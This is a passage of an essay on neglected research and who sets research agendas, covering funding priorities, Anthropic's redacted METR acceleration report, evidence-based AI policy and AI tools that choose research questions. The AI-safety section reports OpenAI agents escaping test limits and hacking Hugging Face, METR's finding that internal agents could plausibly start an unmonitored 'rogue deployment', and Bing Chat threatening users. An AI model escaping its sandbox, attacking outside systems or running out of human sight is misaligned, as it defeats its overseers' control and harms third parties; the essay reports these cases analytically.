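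In Kitcher's imagined discussion, the representatives begin with the preferences they already have. Experts explain what scientists know and what further research might achieve, and the representatives learn what the others need and why. Their preferences change as a result. They then agree on which outcomes matter most, and experts estimate how likely each line of research is to produce them. Finally, the representatives choose how to divide the budget, within moral limits on how scientists may do the work.

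No funder has carried out this procedure, and nobody has measured its effect on funding. Kitcher intended it as an ideal for judging real agendas. A critic of the childhood cancer grants, for example, could ask whether parents, survivors, nurses and laboratory scientists would all have agreed to spend nothing on life in hospital once they had heard one another's reasons. Two critics could imagine that discussion ending differently. They could more easily defend a claim about what people would choose if they first held a real discussion with some of them.

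### Making the research compulsory

A law can make neglected research a condition of receiving public money. A 1993 American law required clinical trials funded by the NIH to include women, and researchers could not cite cost as a reason for leaving them out.

Stacie Geller and colleagues examined the law's results in *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (2018), a review of NIH-funded trials that leading medical journals published in 2015. Among trials that enrolled both sexes, the median share of women was 46%. But only 26% of the trials reported any outcome by sex or took sex into account in the analysis, and this had not improved significantly since the group's reviews of trials from 2004 and 2009. Two decades after the law, most of the published reports still did not show whether the treatments worked as well for women as for men.

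One reason is that comparing the sexes takes a much larger trial. Suppose half the patients are women and the trial is just large enough to detect a certain benefit overall. The estimate for each sex is based on half the patients, so it has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. To detect a difference between the sexes as large as the overall benefit, the trial would therefore need four times as many patients. The NIH requires large trials to allow a "valid analysis" by sex, but its guidelines do not require high statistical power, so researchers can comply and still miss all but very large differences.

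A law can also make companies pay for safety research. Under REACH, a European Union regulation in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical per year generally has to register it and provide safety data. This moves the cost away from the public, as Greenpeace wanted for chlorinated chemicals, but the companies still commission the tests and submit the results. The European Chemicals Agency found that most of the registrations it checked in 2018 lacked important safety information, although it had concentrated on chemicals that already caused concern.

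Laws like these work best when officials can easily check compliance. An official can easily count the women in a trial or see whether a company has submitted a test, but only an expert can judge whether the analysis or the test could have detected a problem.

### Can the public choose well?

If the public is given more influence, organised groups may capture it. A study of civil society organisations in European research projects, described in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, found that these organisations help to give citizens a voice but can represent fairly narrow interests, and that the system favoured highly professional organisations over grassroots ones. A patient group with paid staff is likely to have an advantage over patients who are too ill to attend a meeting.

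This is a good reason to choose participants carefully, but scientists and companies also have interests, and they already have most of the influence. Funders could select some participants by lot, as courts select jurors, and publish each group's ranking separately. Because the childhood cancer partnership had recorded what children wanted, Bish and colleagues could show that the children's first choice had received nothing.

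The public may also be short-sighted. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that nobody can steer basic research towards useful results because nobody can predict its uses. He recalled that neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a practical use for relativity when asked on a radio programme in January 1945, months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

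Polanyi's example is a strong argument against making every physicist promise a practical benefit. It is a much weaker argument against a study of itching in dialysis patients, whose use is obvious in advance. Such studies also need not displace much basic science. The median grant in the childhood cancer survey was about £125,000. One grant of that size for each of the five unfunded questions would cost about £625,000, or 0.6% of the total.

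Polanyi also thought that only scientists could judge which problems were worth attempting, and they do usually know better than patients what is feasible. A campaigner could easily demand something impossible, like searching one by one for every unsafe chlorinated chemical. But whether research is feasible is a separate question from whether it is important. Kitcher leaves experts to estimate feasibility and asks representatives of everyone to decide which outcomes matter. Knowing about kidney disease is not enough to determine whether another year of life matters more to patients than relief from constant itching.

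The division is imperfect because scientists may be too optimistic about their own methods and too pessimistic about unfamiliar ones. A funder can ask scientists from more than one specialty for estimates and later check how accurate the estimates were.

### Research that should stay undone

Some research may be better left undone. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher considers research into whether members of a disadvantaged group have less natural ability than other people. He argues that the evidence on such questions is usually ambiguous, and that people in a prejudiced society will overrate whatever seems to confirm the prejudice. The research is therefore likely to make life worse for the group even if the evidence does not support the prejudice. Kitcher concludes that scientists in such a society should not do it, but he opposes an official ban because people would take it as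 a sign that the authorities were hiding the truth.

The argument depends on how people respond to evidence, which varies by society and topic. It does not rule out all research on differences between groups. Studies of women's heart attacks looked for such differences, but women stood to gain from better treatment and were dying because the question had been neglected.

Research can also be dangerous if it succeeds. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause at first covered some work that scientists wanted for developing treatments, and the NIH exempted several projects. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

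People disagreed about whether this policy was too strict or too lenient, but they could read it, object to it and ask for exemptions. Researchers who quietly drop a topic out of fear, as some of Kempner's interviewees did, give nobody that opportunity. A funder that decides to leave a question unstudied should therefore record the decision and say whether it considers the research dangerous or merely unpromising. It should also set a date for reconsidering, because new methods might make the research safer or more promising.

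### How to choose among the remaining gaps

A funder with a list of gaps and a limited budget can first ask whose decision each study would change. If researchers found that short bursts of pollution made people ill, Louisiana could introduce limits for one-hour exposures, which North Carolina already has for some chemicals. If nobody would act differently whatever the result, the funder has to justify the study as basic science. Some requests may not need research. The question about being in hospital mentions better food, internet and toys, which a hospital could provide without waiting for a trial.

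Next, the funder should check whether the study could settle the question well enough to affect that decision. In the earlier example, the chemical had a 10% chance of being harmful at low doses. Suppose a regulator would restrict it if that chance rose above 30%. A positive result from the study with 80% power would be enough for a restriction, but a positive result from the study with 10% power would raise the chance only to 18%. Neither outcome of the weaker study would change the regulator's decision, so it would not be worth funding for this purpose, even at a low price.

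The last question is who would otherwise pay for the research. Companies have good reason to fund trials of promising new drugs, and 29 of the 30 funders in the childhood cancer survey had already supported work on kinder treatments, so another grant for such work may only replace money that someone else would have spent. If a product may be causing harm, the law can make its manufacturer pay for research while an independent body chooses the researchers and methods, so that the manufacturer can't select favourable ones. Public money can strengthen an industry's influence if the funder rewards the quantity of research, so it is not a remedy by itself.

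One of the five unfunded questions in the survey concerned the long-term effects of the antibiotics, painkillers and laxatives that children take during cancer treatment. Doctors could use the answer to change what they prescribe, but companies have little reason to look for harm from cheap, established medicines. Studying all these medicines at once would be difficult because the sickest children probably take the most of them and might have more problems later anyway. A trial that randomly assigned children to one of two common laxatives could give a clear answer to a smaller question.

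## What AI safety research leaves unstudied, and who decides

AI safety researchers try to find and reduce the harms that AI systems may cause. Much of this research comes from the companies that build the most capable systems. These companies choose their own research questions, and they control models and data that other researchers would need to study many of the questions the companies pass over.

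### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly text-producing systems, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, with help from a language model. When institutions shared a paper, each received credit in proportion to its number of authors.

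By this count, the universities published 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies published 1,527, but the companies' papers received about 120,000 citations, compared with about 79,000 for the universities' papers. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' most influential safety research was on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and on testing models, mostly before release. The universities did far more of the influential research on bias.

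Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas in which systems already in use could do serious harm. Only 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers matched. Dividing their counts by the totals gives each area's share:

| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
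| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar effects | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. That conclusion fits medicine and misinformation, but companies devoted twice as large a share of their research to accuracy as universities did, and the two groups hardly differed in several other areas. Most of the shortage of research is common to both. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although the company Character.AI already faced lawsuits over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

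A keyword search will miss some relevant papers. The medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", for example, so the search could have overlooked an abstract that mentioned only patients. The sample also leaves out most of the world's universities, as well as the system cards in which companies report tests of each new model. These omissions probably make the gaps look wider than they are. On the other hand, only about a quarter of the medical papers were about safety.

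As with the EPA's priority chemicals, a critic can compare this research with the institutions' own priorities. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies count persuasion and misinformation among the most serious risks of their models. It is hard to see why a company would devote less than 1% of its papers to a subject it considers so dangerous.

They blame the pattern partly on commercial incentives and partly on a concern with existential risk, which they think favours speculative future dangers over present harms. But whether that concern distorts the agenda depends on how one measures need, just as which disease is most neglected depends on whether one counts deaths or years of healthy life lost. Research on autonomous AI looks excessive if need is measured by lawsuits, but there may be too little of it if need is measured by the worst that could happen.

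Some of the danger is also already real. In a letter to the British government, Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, described how several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (House of Commons, 2026). A field that had studied only the harms already before the courts would have been badly prepared for this.

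The count covers only published research, and companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a news report that it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A company could have studied what makes its chatbot addictive without telling anyone. Readers would know no more than if the study had never been done, but the remedy would be for the company to disclose its findings rather than for a funder to pay for new research.

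### What outsiders cannot study

Companies can see how their models respond to millions of users. They also have reports of safety incidents, the data they used to adjust each model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. Outsiders mostly have to rely on incidents that reach the press and on a few collections of conversations, many of them old. According to Strauss and colleagues, this makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to verify companies' safety claims.

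Many businesses build products on another company's model, and these products may lack the safeguards of that company's own app. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many of these businesses add safeguards of their own. Anthropic had a tool for analysing conversations without exposing users' identities, but at the time it covered only users of Anthropic's app, not businesses that built on its models.

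Missing data can't explain every gap. A university psychologist could recruit people who use companion chatbots and follow them for a year without any company's permission. If the six universities published nothing on the subject, habit, cost or a lack of interested funders probably contributed too.

Outside researchers often cannot study the most capable models either, because companies use them internally before releasing them, or never release them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the few outside groups to have studied such models. For a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any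 human knowing. Nobody could have established this by testing public models alone.

Computing power can also affect what outside researchers find out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks companies can do much more than outsiders even with the same model, because they run it on vastly more computing power. A university might therefore test a model thoroughly and still not find out what its developer can do with it.

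METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to their models. A company that dislikes METR's findings could therefore refuse it access next time. This resembles the position of the cardiologist Winkle, who lost his contracts after finding signs that heart drugs were dangerous. There is no evidence that any AI company has treated METR this way, and METR has published findings that the companies may not have welcomed.

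Public funders could pay for research that companies avoid, provided the funders are independent. In her letter, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds advanced research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had in place. Her letter does not show that any grant decision changed. To find out, an investigator would need to know which decisions Clifford took part in and compare ARIA's grants before and after his appointment at Anthropic.

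Strauss and colleagues propose different levels of access to companies' records. Vetted academics could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would also need some legal protection, because logs that reveal bias or a privacy breach could be used against them in court. Without that protection, they have good reason not to share such logs, and perhaps not to examine them closely.

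### A finding without its evidence

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR investigate whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, and thought that AI was responsible for much of the speedup.

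Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

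The public evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis of test scores put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks gave estimates from 1.1, or almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish.

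Even the 1.9 figure depends on data that outsiders did not previously have. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models could argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Adding the scores of Anthropic's internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. An analyst who had only the public scores might have reasoned well and still reached the wrong conclusion.

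Anthropic's public statements show how an accurate sentence can leave the wrong impression. In a risk report published in August, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below "a factor of 2", which few readers would have taken to mean a number so close to two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

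The difference matters because Anthropic has thresholds at which faster progress is supposed to trigger extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Proctor's three kinds of ignorance help describe this case, though none fits it neatly. The redactions could be a strategic ploy, since Proctor includes deliberate secrets in that category and Anthropic withheld the evidence on purpose to keep rivals from using it. They could also be selective choice, in which the company set out to protect its lead and the public's ignorance about risk was a side effect. The case is clearly not ignorance as a native state, because Anthropic and METR both have information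 that the public lacks.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different people's ignorance. Anthropic wanted to keep information from rival developers, and as a result legislators don't have it either. The closest parallel is the military's secrecy about the magnetic stripes on the seafloor, which also kept evidence from geologists.

The company may also benefit from the legislators' ignorance, because vague warnings are easier to ignore than detailed ones. But Anthropic invited the investigation and let METR publish an alarming conclusion that went further than its own August report, which the tobacco committee's lawyers probably would not have allowed. Still, permission to publish doesn't prove candour, because the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may be glad to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

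One way to choose between these readings is to offer the company a form of disclosure that its stated reason would not rule out. On 4 December 2026, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company could not give it the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, recognising the case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

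Members of Parliament do not build AI models, so the fear of helping competitors is a much weaker reason to refuse them a confidential copy, although it still has some force because committees can leak. If Anthropic refuses even a supervised reading, that fear will explain less of its behaviour.

Anthropic's redactions were meant to remove information that would help other developers move faster. Details of a method that greatly speeds up research would be more useful to a rival than details of one that failed, so the hidden evidence may point to more acceleration than the published evidence does. Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting at this. The inference is fairly weak, though, because news of a dead end can also save a rival time.

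### Should policy wait for evidence?

Legislators now have a serious finding that they can't check, and some people think governments should be slow to act in that situation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, saying that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence for the mass-casualty harms the bill addressed. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to wait until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

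Critics sometimes underestimate the case for waiting. People can imagine more disasters than a government could regulate, and a rule written for the wrong danger costs money, may be hard to repeal, and can distract officials from the right one. It is also sensible to ask about marginal risk, because restricting a chatbot will achieve very little if a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine.

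*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is a biased sample, because it depends on what companies disclose, what is easy to measure, who does the research and who pays for it. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect the risks that nobody was able or willing to study. If companies will disclose the evidence only when a law requires it, and legislators won't pass that law without the evidence, the legislators could wait forever.

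In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Researchers can easily train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler biases in its associations persist and are harder to detect. A research community concentrated in a few countries may know a lot about race in America but overlook caste in India.

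The example of the space shuttle Challenger is less convincing. It flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to discount warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since a vehicle that fails one time in ten has a 39% chance of succeeding nine times in a row. But because there were warnings, the disaster is a reason to heed evidence of danger and is less useful for deciding what to do when there is none.

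Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food packaging. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence.

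For example, if nobody studies the chemical, the regulator who must decide whether to restrict it will not change her estimate of the risk and will never act, even if the chemical is harmful. A rule that requires the study commits her only to looking at the result.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 such rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, pay for, or at least submit to, independent risk assessments, monitor models after release, and report serious incidents. The public would get redacted documents and the authorities unredacted ones, so the British government could see evidence of this kind without relying on Anthropic to share it voluntarily.

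They expect companies to complain about the burden. They reply that process rules cost far less than bans, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That may be true for a company the size of Google, but they don't estimate the cost for smaller developers. The greater danger may be that companies comply without producing anything informative, as happened when many American clinical trials included women but didn't report results by sex.

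They also expect the objection that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. They answer that it would do so only if the information persuaded legislators that such laws were needed. This is a good answer to anyone who says policy should follow the evidence.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. One of the main targets of the criticism is an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani's group also supports incident reporting and further research on risk. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether the law should require disclosure now. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on that question, because the case for waiting applies mostly to rules that are costly and hard to undo.

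The International AI Safety Report 2026, written with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little is also risky. Some delay is unavoidable, because a harm that takes five years to appear takes at least five years to observe. But a company could share evidence it already has with a regulator within a day.

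Regulators and evaluators may not be the only people who need to see the evidence about AI risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Instead, it gives evaluators such as METR deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for an auditor to apply.

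Cotra's objection is strongest against relying on evaluators alone. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants have agreed in public on how to keep them. METR's own staff disagreed about how fast Anthropic was moving, and outside scientists with the same data might have found a mistake or a better method. Publishing technical details could still speed up a dangerous race, so it is sensible to ask for more openness about methods and results than about the techniques that make models better.

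### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. They print three unlabelled quotations urging caution about regulation and invite readers to guess each source. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from Lofgren's letter about AI.

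The striking resemblance in wording proves little, since campaigners against pollution can also sound like cigarette companies. A more informative test is whether researchers could produce evidence that would satisfy the people asking for it. Casado's demand could pass, because researchers can compare how well people complete a dangerous task with an AI model and with ordinary software. Casper and colleagues complain that the milestones in Bommasani's article are too vague for anyone to tell when scientists have reached them. This criticism is fair, and it is more damaging than the resemblance.

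Financial ties between technology companies and researchers are well documented. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had worked for or received money from large technology companies. They also point out that Bommasani's article did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI companies. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The authors should have disclosed these ties, but the omission does not show that they were insincere about wanting evidence.

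There is also some evidence that Facebook kept unwelcome research to itself. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal studies in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Facebook replied that critics had quoted the research selectively and that many teenagers had said the app helped them. This case concerns social media rather than the language models that safety researchers now study, but several companies build both.

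Casper and colleagues cite no evidence about AI developers comparable to the tobacco memo that called doubt "our product". Some developers have behaved very differently from the cigarette companies, which denied for decades that anyone had proved their product harmful. White told the Commons committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down and for laws to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Chan and Huamani write that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supports giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

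So the comparison fits these developers badly on manufactured doubt. It fits better on control of the evidence, since a company can warn the public about AI in general and still withhold the details others need to judge its own conduct.

The lack of incriminating memos is also weaker evidence of innocence than it was in the 1960s. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies about what employees put in writing, because an engineer's email about a hazard can help opponents in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice may leave little for a court to find, and its own managers may never learn of the hazard. This is one reason Casper and colleagues want the law to require written risk assessments.

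## What gaps automated choice of research questions could create

Automated prioritization is the use of AI systems to generate, rank or select research questions. Until recently people made these choices, and the gaps they left reflected their funding, rules, fears and assumptions. AI systems that take over part of the work could fill some of those gaps, copy others or create new ones, depending largely on where they get their questions.

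### How two systems pick questions

*SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) describes a program that looks for problems that several papers point towards but none states. Its example comes from research on bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards. Researchers had shown that a popular algorithm did about as well as possible when rewards stayed within fixed limits. It was much less clear how well an algorithm could do when rewards were occasionally enormous, until other researchers worked it out. Someone who read the earlier papers together could have noticed the gap.

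SGHA collects papers on a topic the user gives it. A language model extracts short statements from each paper, such as "method A assumes bounded rewards" or "method B fails under sudden changes", and links each one to the supporting passage. The program joins these statements into a network and searches it for fixed patterns. In one pattern, a method relies on an assumption, and the papers also report a failure when a related condition changes. Other patterns include several methods failing under the same condition and a limitation that several papers mention but none resolves.

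SGHA treats each match as a candidate and checks whether other papers in the collection already cover it. Separate runs of the language model then look for supporting evidence and counterevidence, and assess whether the problem is feasible to study. Candidates that pass a fixed threshold are written up as research problems, some cautious and some bold, and a further check removes versions that only sound more ambitious. In a trial on five areas of machine learning, the program went from 1,250 papers to 39 verified gaps and then to 15 groups of related problems. It can return nothing if the evidence is too weak.

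*AI-Supervisor* (Long, 2026) leaves more of the choice to the user. Long argues that a few institutions decide most of what AI researchers study, and wants anyone with a question to have a research team. The user describes an interest in plain language and supplies a few papers. The system proposes ten directions, scores them for novelty, feasibility and impact, and lets the user pick one.

AI agents then search 6 to 12 journals, conferences and similar venues, and the system keeps the 20 highest-ranked papers. If at least three papers share a limitation, the system records it as a gap in the field. Other agents run experiments to find where existing methods fail, and a gap counts as verified when at least two agents report it. The system then tries to develop a solution, which must meet ten criteria before the project can go ahead.

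### What a missing question would need

Both systems begin with published papers. Gharat and Komiyama accept this limit and intend SGHA for problems whose evidence is "already partly visible in a scientific corpus".

A program that chooses research questions by reading published papers can miss a gap even when those papers show part of it. Suppose such a program had read the medical literature of the 1980s, when researchers tested heart treatments mostly on men. If the reports said who had taken part, the program could have recorded that many conclusions assumed male patients. To identify the gap, it would also have needed a paper reporting that something went wrong in women, and researchers had published few of those. The gap around the peacock flower would have been even harder to find. Merian published the plant's use in a book about insects, which a program collecting papers on medicines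 might never have included.

If a question is absent from the papers, the user can still type it in, or someone can add other documents that raise it, such as patients' lists of priorities, a regulator's list of untested chemicals, or complaints from people who live beside a refinery. An agent could also discover the question by chance during an experiment, although AI-Supervisor's agents experiment only on existing methods and benchmarks (standard tests). If no document hints at a question and no experiment the system can run would reveal it, the system has the same blind spot as the field.

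Technical problems can also cause an automated system to miss a question. SGHA failed to get usable text from 201 of its 1,250 papers, including 113 of the 250 on reasoning. A limitation that appeared only in those papers could not have become a candidate.

AI-Supervisor would reject much undone science for another reason. One of its ten criteria requires a research gap to come from the system's own experiments and rules out the complaint that "nobody tested X". The rule makes sense in machine learning, where anyone can combine an existing method with an existing dataset and call the result new. But the people living near Louisiana's refineries made exactly this complaint, that nobody had tested whether short bursts of pollution harmed them.

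### Learning from past attention

Scientists also get most of their ideas from the literature, so the important comparison is between AI systems and people who start from the same papers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, made this comparison with 219,655 ideas from five agent systems and five language models. Each idea started from five related papers, and all the systems were told to be novel. They used a text model to measure how much the ideas differed in meaning.

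The AI ideas were more alike than human papers from the same research area. The average distance between the ideas was 0.554, about 7.5% less than the 0.599 between the papers. The pattern held in 11 of 12 scientific fields, all except mathematics. The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers, with an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those starting papers.

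The second comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A scientist may cite a paper only for its method and then study something unrelated, whereas the AI systems had to build on the papers they received. The first comparison is fairer, but a 7.5% difference in average distance does not show which questions are missing.

Asking a system for novel ideas may not be enough to get varied ones. Agent Laboratory was instructed to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before", and its ideas were almost as far from the starting papers as those of human scientists. But they were also more alike than those of any other system. They apparently departed from the literature in much the same directions each time.

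Tang and Yang also found that AI ideas covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the next year's research, compared with 36.5% for the human papers. They count this against the AI systems. But it could be a good sign for someone looking for neglected questions, because a system that avoided fashionable topics would also score badly. To find out, somebody would have to read the ideas that missed the popular keywords and judge whether they were worth pursuing.

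The same problem affects tests of AI-Supervisor. In its main test, the "correct" gap for each of 27 tasks was the one a particular published paper later addressed. The system matched that gap exactly in 12 tasks. A developer who used this score to improve a system would make it better at finding questions that people had already found.

A second AI system may not be a reliable way to filter out unoriginal questions. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers with questions that language models generated from the same background literature. AI judges rated the generated questions as highly novel and often preferred them to the papers' questions, but human experts preferred the papers' questions.

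The questions taken from published papers had an advantage, because those papers were highly cited and had already passed peer review. Still, the experts complained that many generated questions were narrow or tied too closely to one source. The AI judges often missed this unless the researchers explicitly prompted them about it. So a laboratory that uses one model to propose questions and another to rank them should at least include breadth in the ranking instructions.

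### Preferring results that a machine can check

An automated system can run thousands of projects only if software can judge which ones succeeded. AI-Supervisor requires a new method to beat at least two published methods on those methods' own measures, with strong statistical evidence. Research on image recognition can meet this requirement because the field has standard tests, but research on why patients stop taking a medicine may have no published method or score to beat.

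There is some evidence that scientists who use AI already concentrate on topics with plenty of data. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* has since published. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, checked its accuracy against experts' judgements, and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

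They then drew batches of papers that used AI and batches that didn't, and measured the range of topics in each. The typical AI batch covered a 4.63% narrower range. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that scientists were concentrating on popular work without building on each other's results. The amount of AI used on a topic was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity or its priority for funders.

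Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Their results are good evidence that AI papers are concentrated where data are plentiful, but weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science. Papers that use any particular tool may well cover a narrower range of topics than all the rest. Electron microscopes, for example, suit only some questions, but that doesn't show that they narrowed biology. To show that AI has narrowed science, researchers would have to find that scientists had abandoned other topics or that new scientists had avoided them.

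Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. In their results, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. These rewards may draw ambitious scientists to data-rich topics, though the most productive scientists may also have been quicker to adopt AI, which could explain part of the difference.

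*When AI Meets Science* (2026) likewise found that AI-based papers from 2004 to 2024 concentrated on fewer topics. It also compares papers with and without AI, so it has the same weakness. Both studies mostly cover older forms of machine learning, in which scientists chose the question and used AI to analyse the data, so they provide little evidence about systems that choose questions themselves.

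### Many users of the same few models

If a thousand laboratories all ask the same model what to do next, they may all make the same mistake, whereas laboratories that rely on their own judgement will make different ones. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation of 100 research teams to study when this would matter.

All the teams work on the same problem, such as a treatment for a neglected disease. A team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions. An AI adviser can help with ten of them, such as how to screen molecules by computer, but not with the other ten, such as how to plan for patients who miss doses. In the main version, the value of each decision depends on nine others. In each round, a team looks at what its neighbours are doing, tries a change of its own, or asks the adviser. The adviser recommends the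 ten computational decisions of the team that is doing best, and the team that asked adopts them if they improve its results.

The adviser reduced the variety of strategies by about 25% on average, but this did not always make the final results worse. If the computational decisions had little to do with the other decisions, moderate use of the adviser improved the results, because a good screening method worked for almost everyone. If the two kinds of decision were closely connected, the adviser helped very little and heavy use made the results worse, because a screening method that suited the leading team could be wrong for a team with different patients.

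With the adviser, teams that could explore 15 of the 20 decisions on their own improved faster at first but often ended up worse off than similar teams without an adviser. They had agreed on a fairly good strategy before anyone found a better one.

Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two remedies. Recommending the decisions of a random team from the top tenth helped only when the two kinds of decision were largely independent. Recommending the single change that would most help the particular team worked in many more conditions, and worked even better when teams spent their own time on the decisions that the adviser could not help with. They admit that this personalised adviser is highly idealised, because it knows each team's whole situation and always identifies the best change.

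Scientists in this simulation cannot switch to another problem, so it covers how they answer a question rather than which one they ask. Its relevance to research agendas also depends on whether real models give different users similar advice.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most of the metaphors fell into two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this example and objects that the original study had no human answers for comparison. Without them, nobody can tell whether people given the same task would have been more original.

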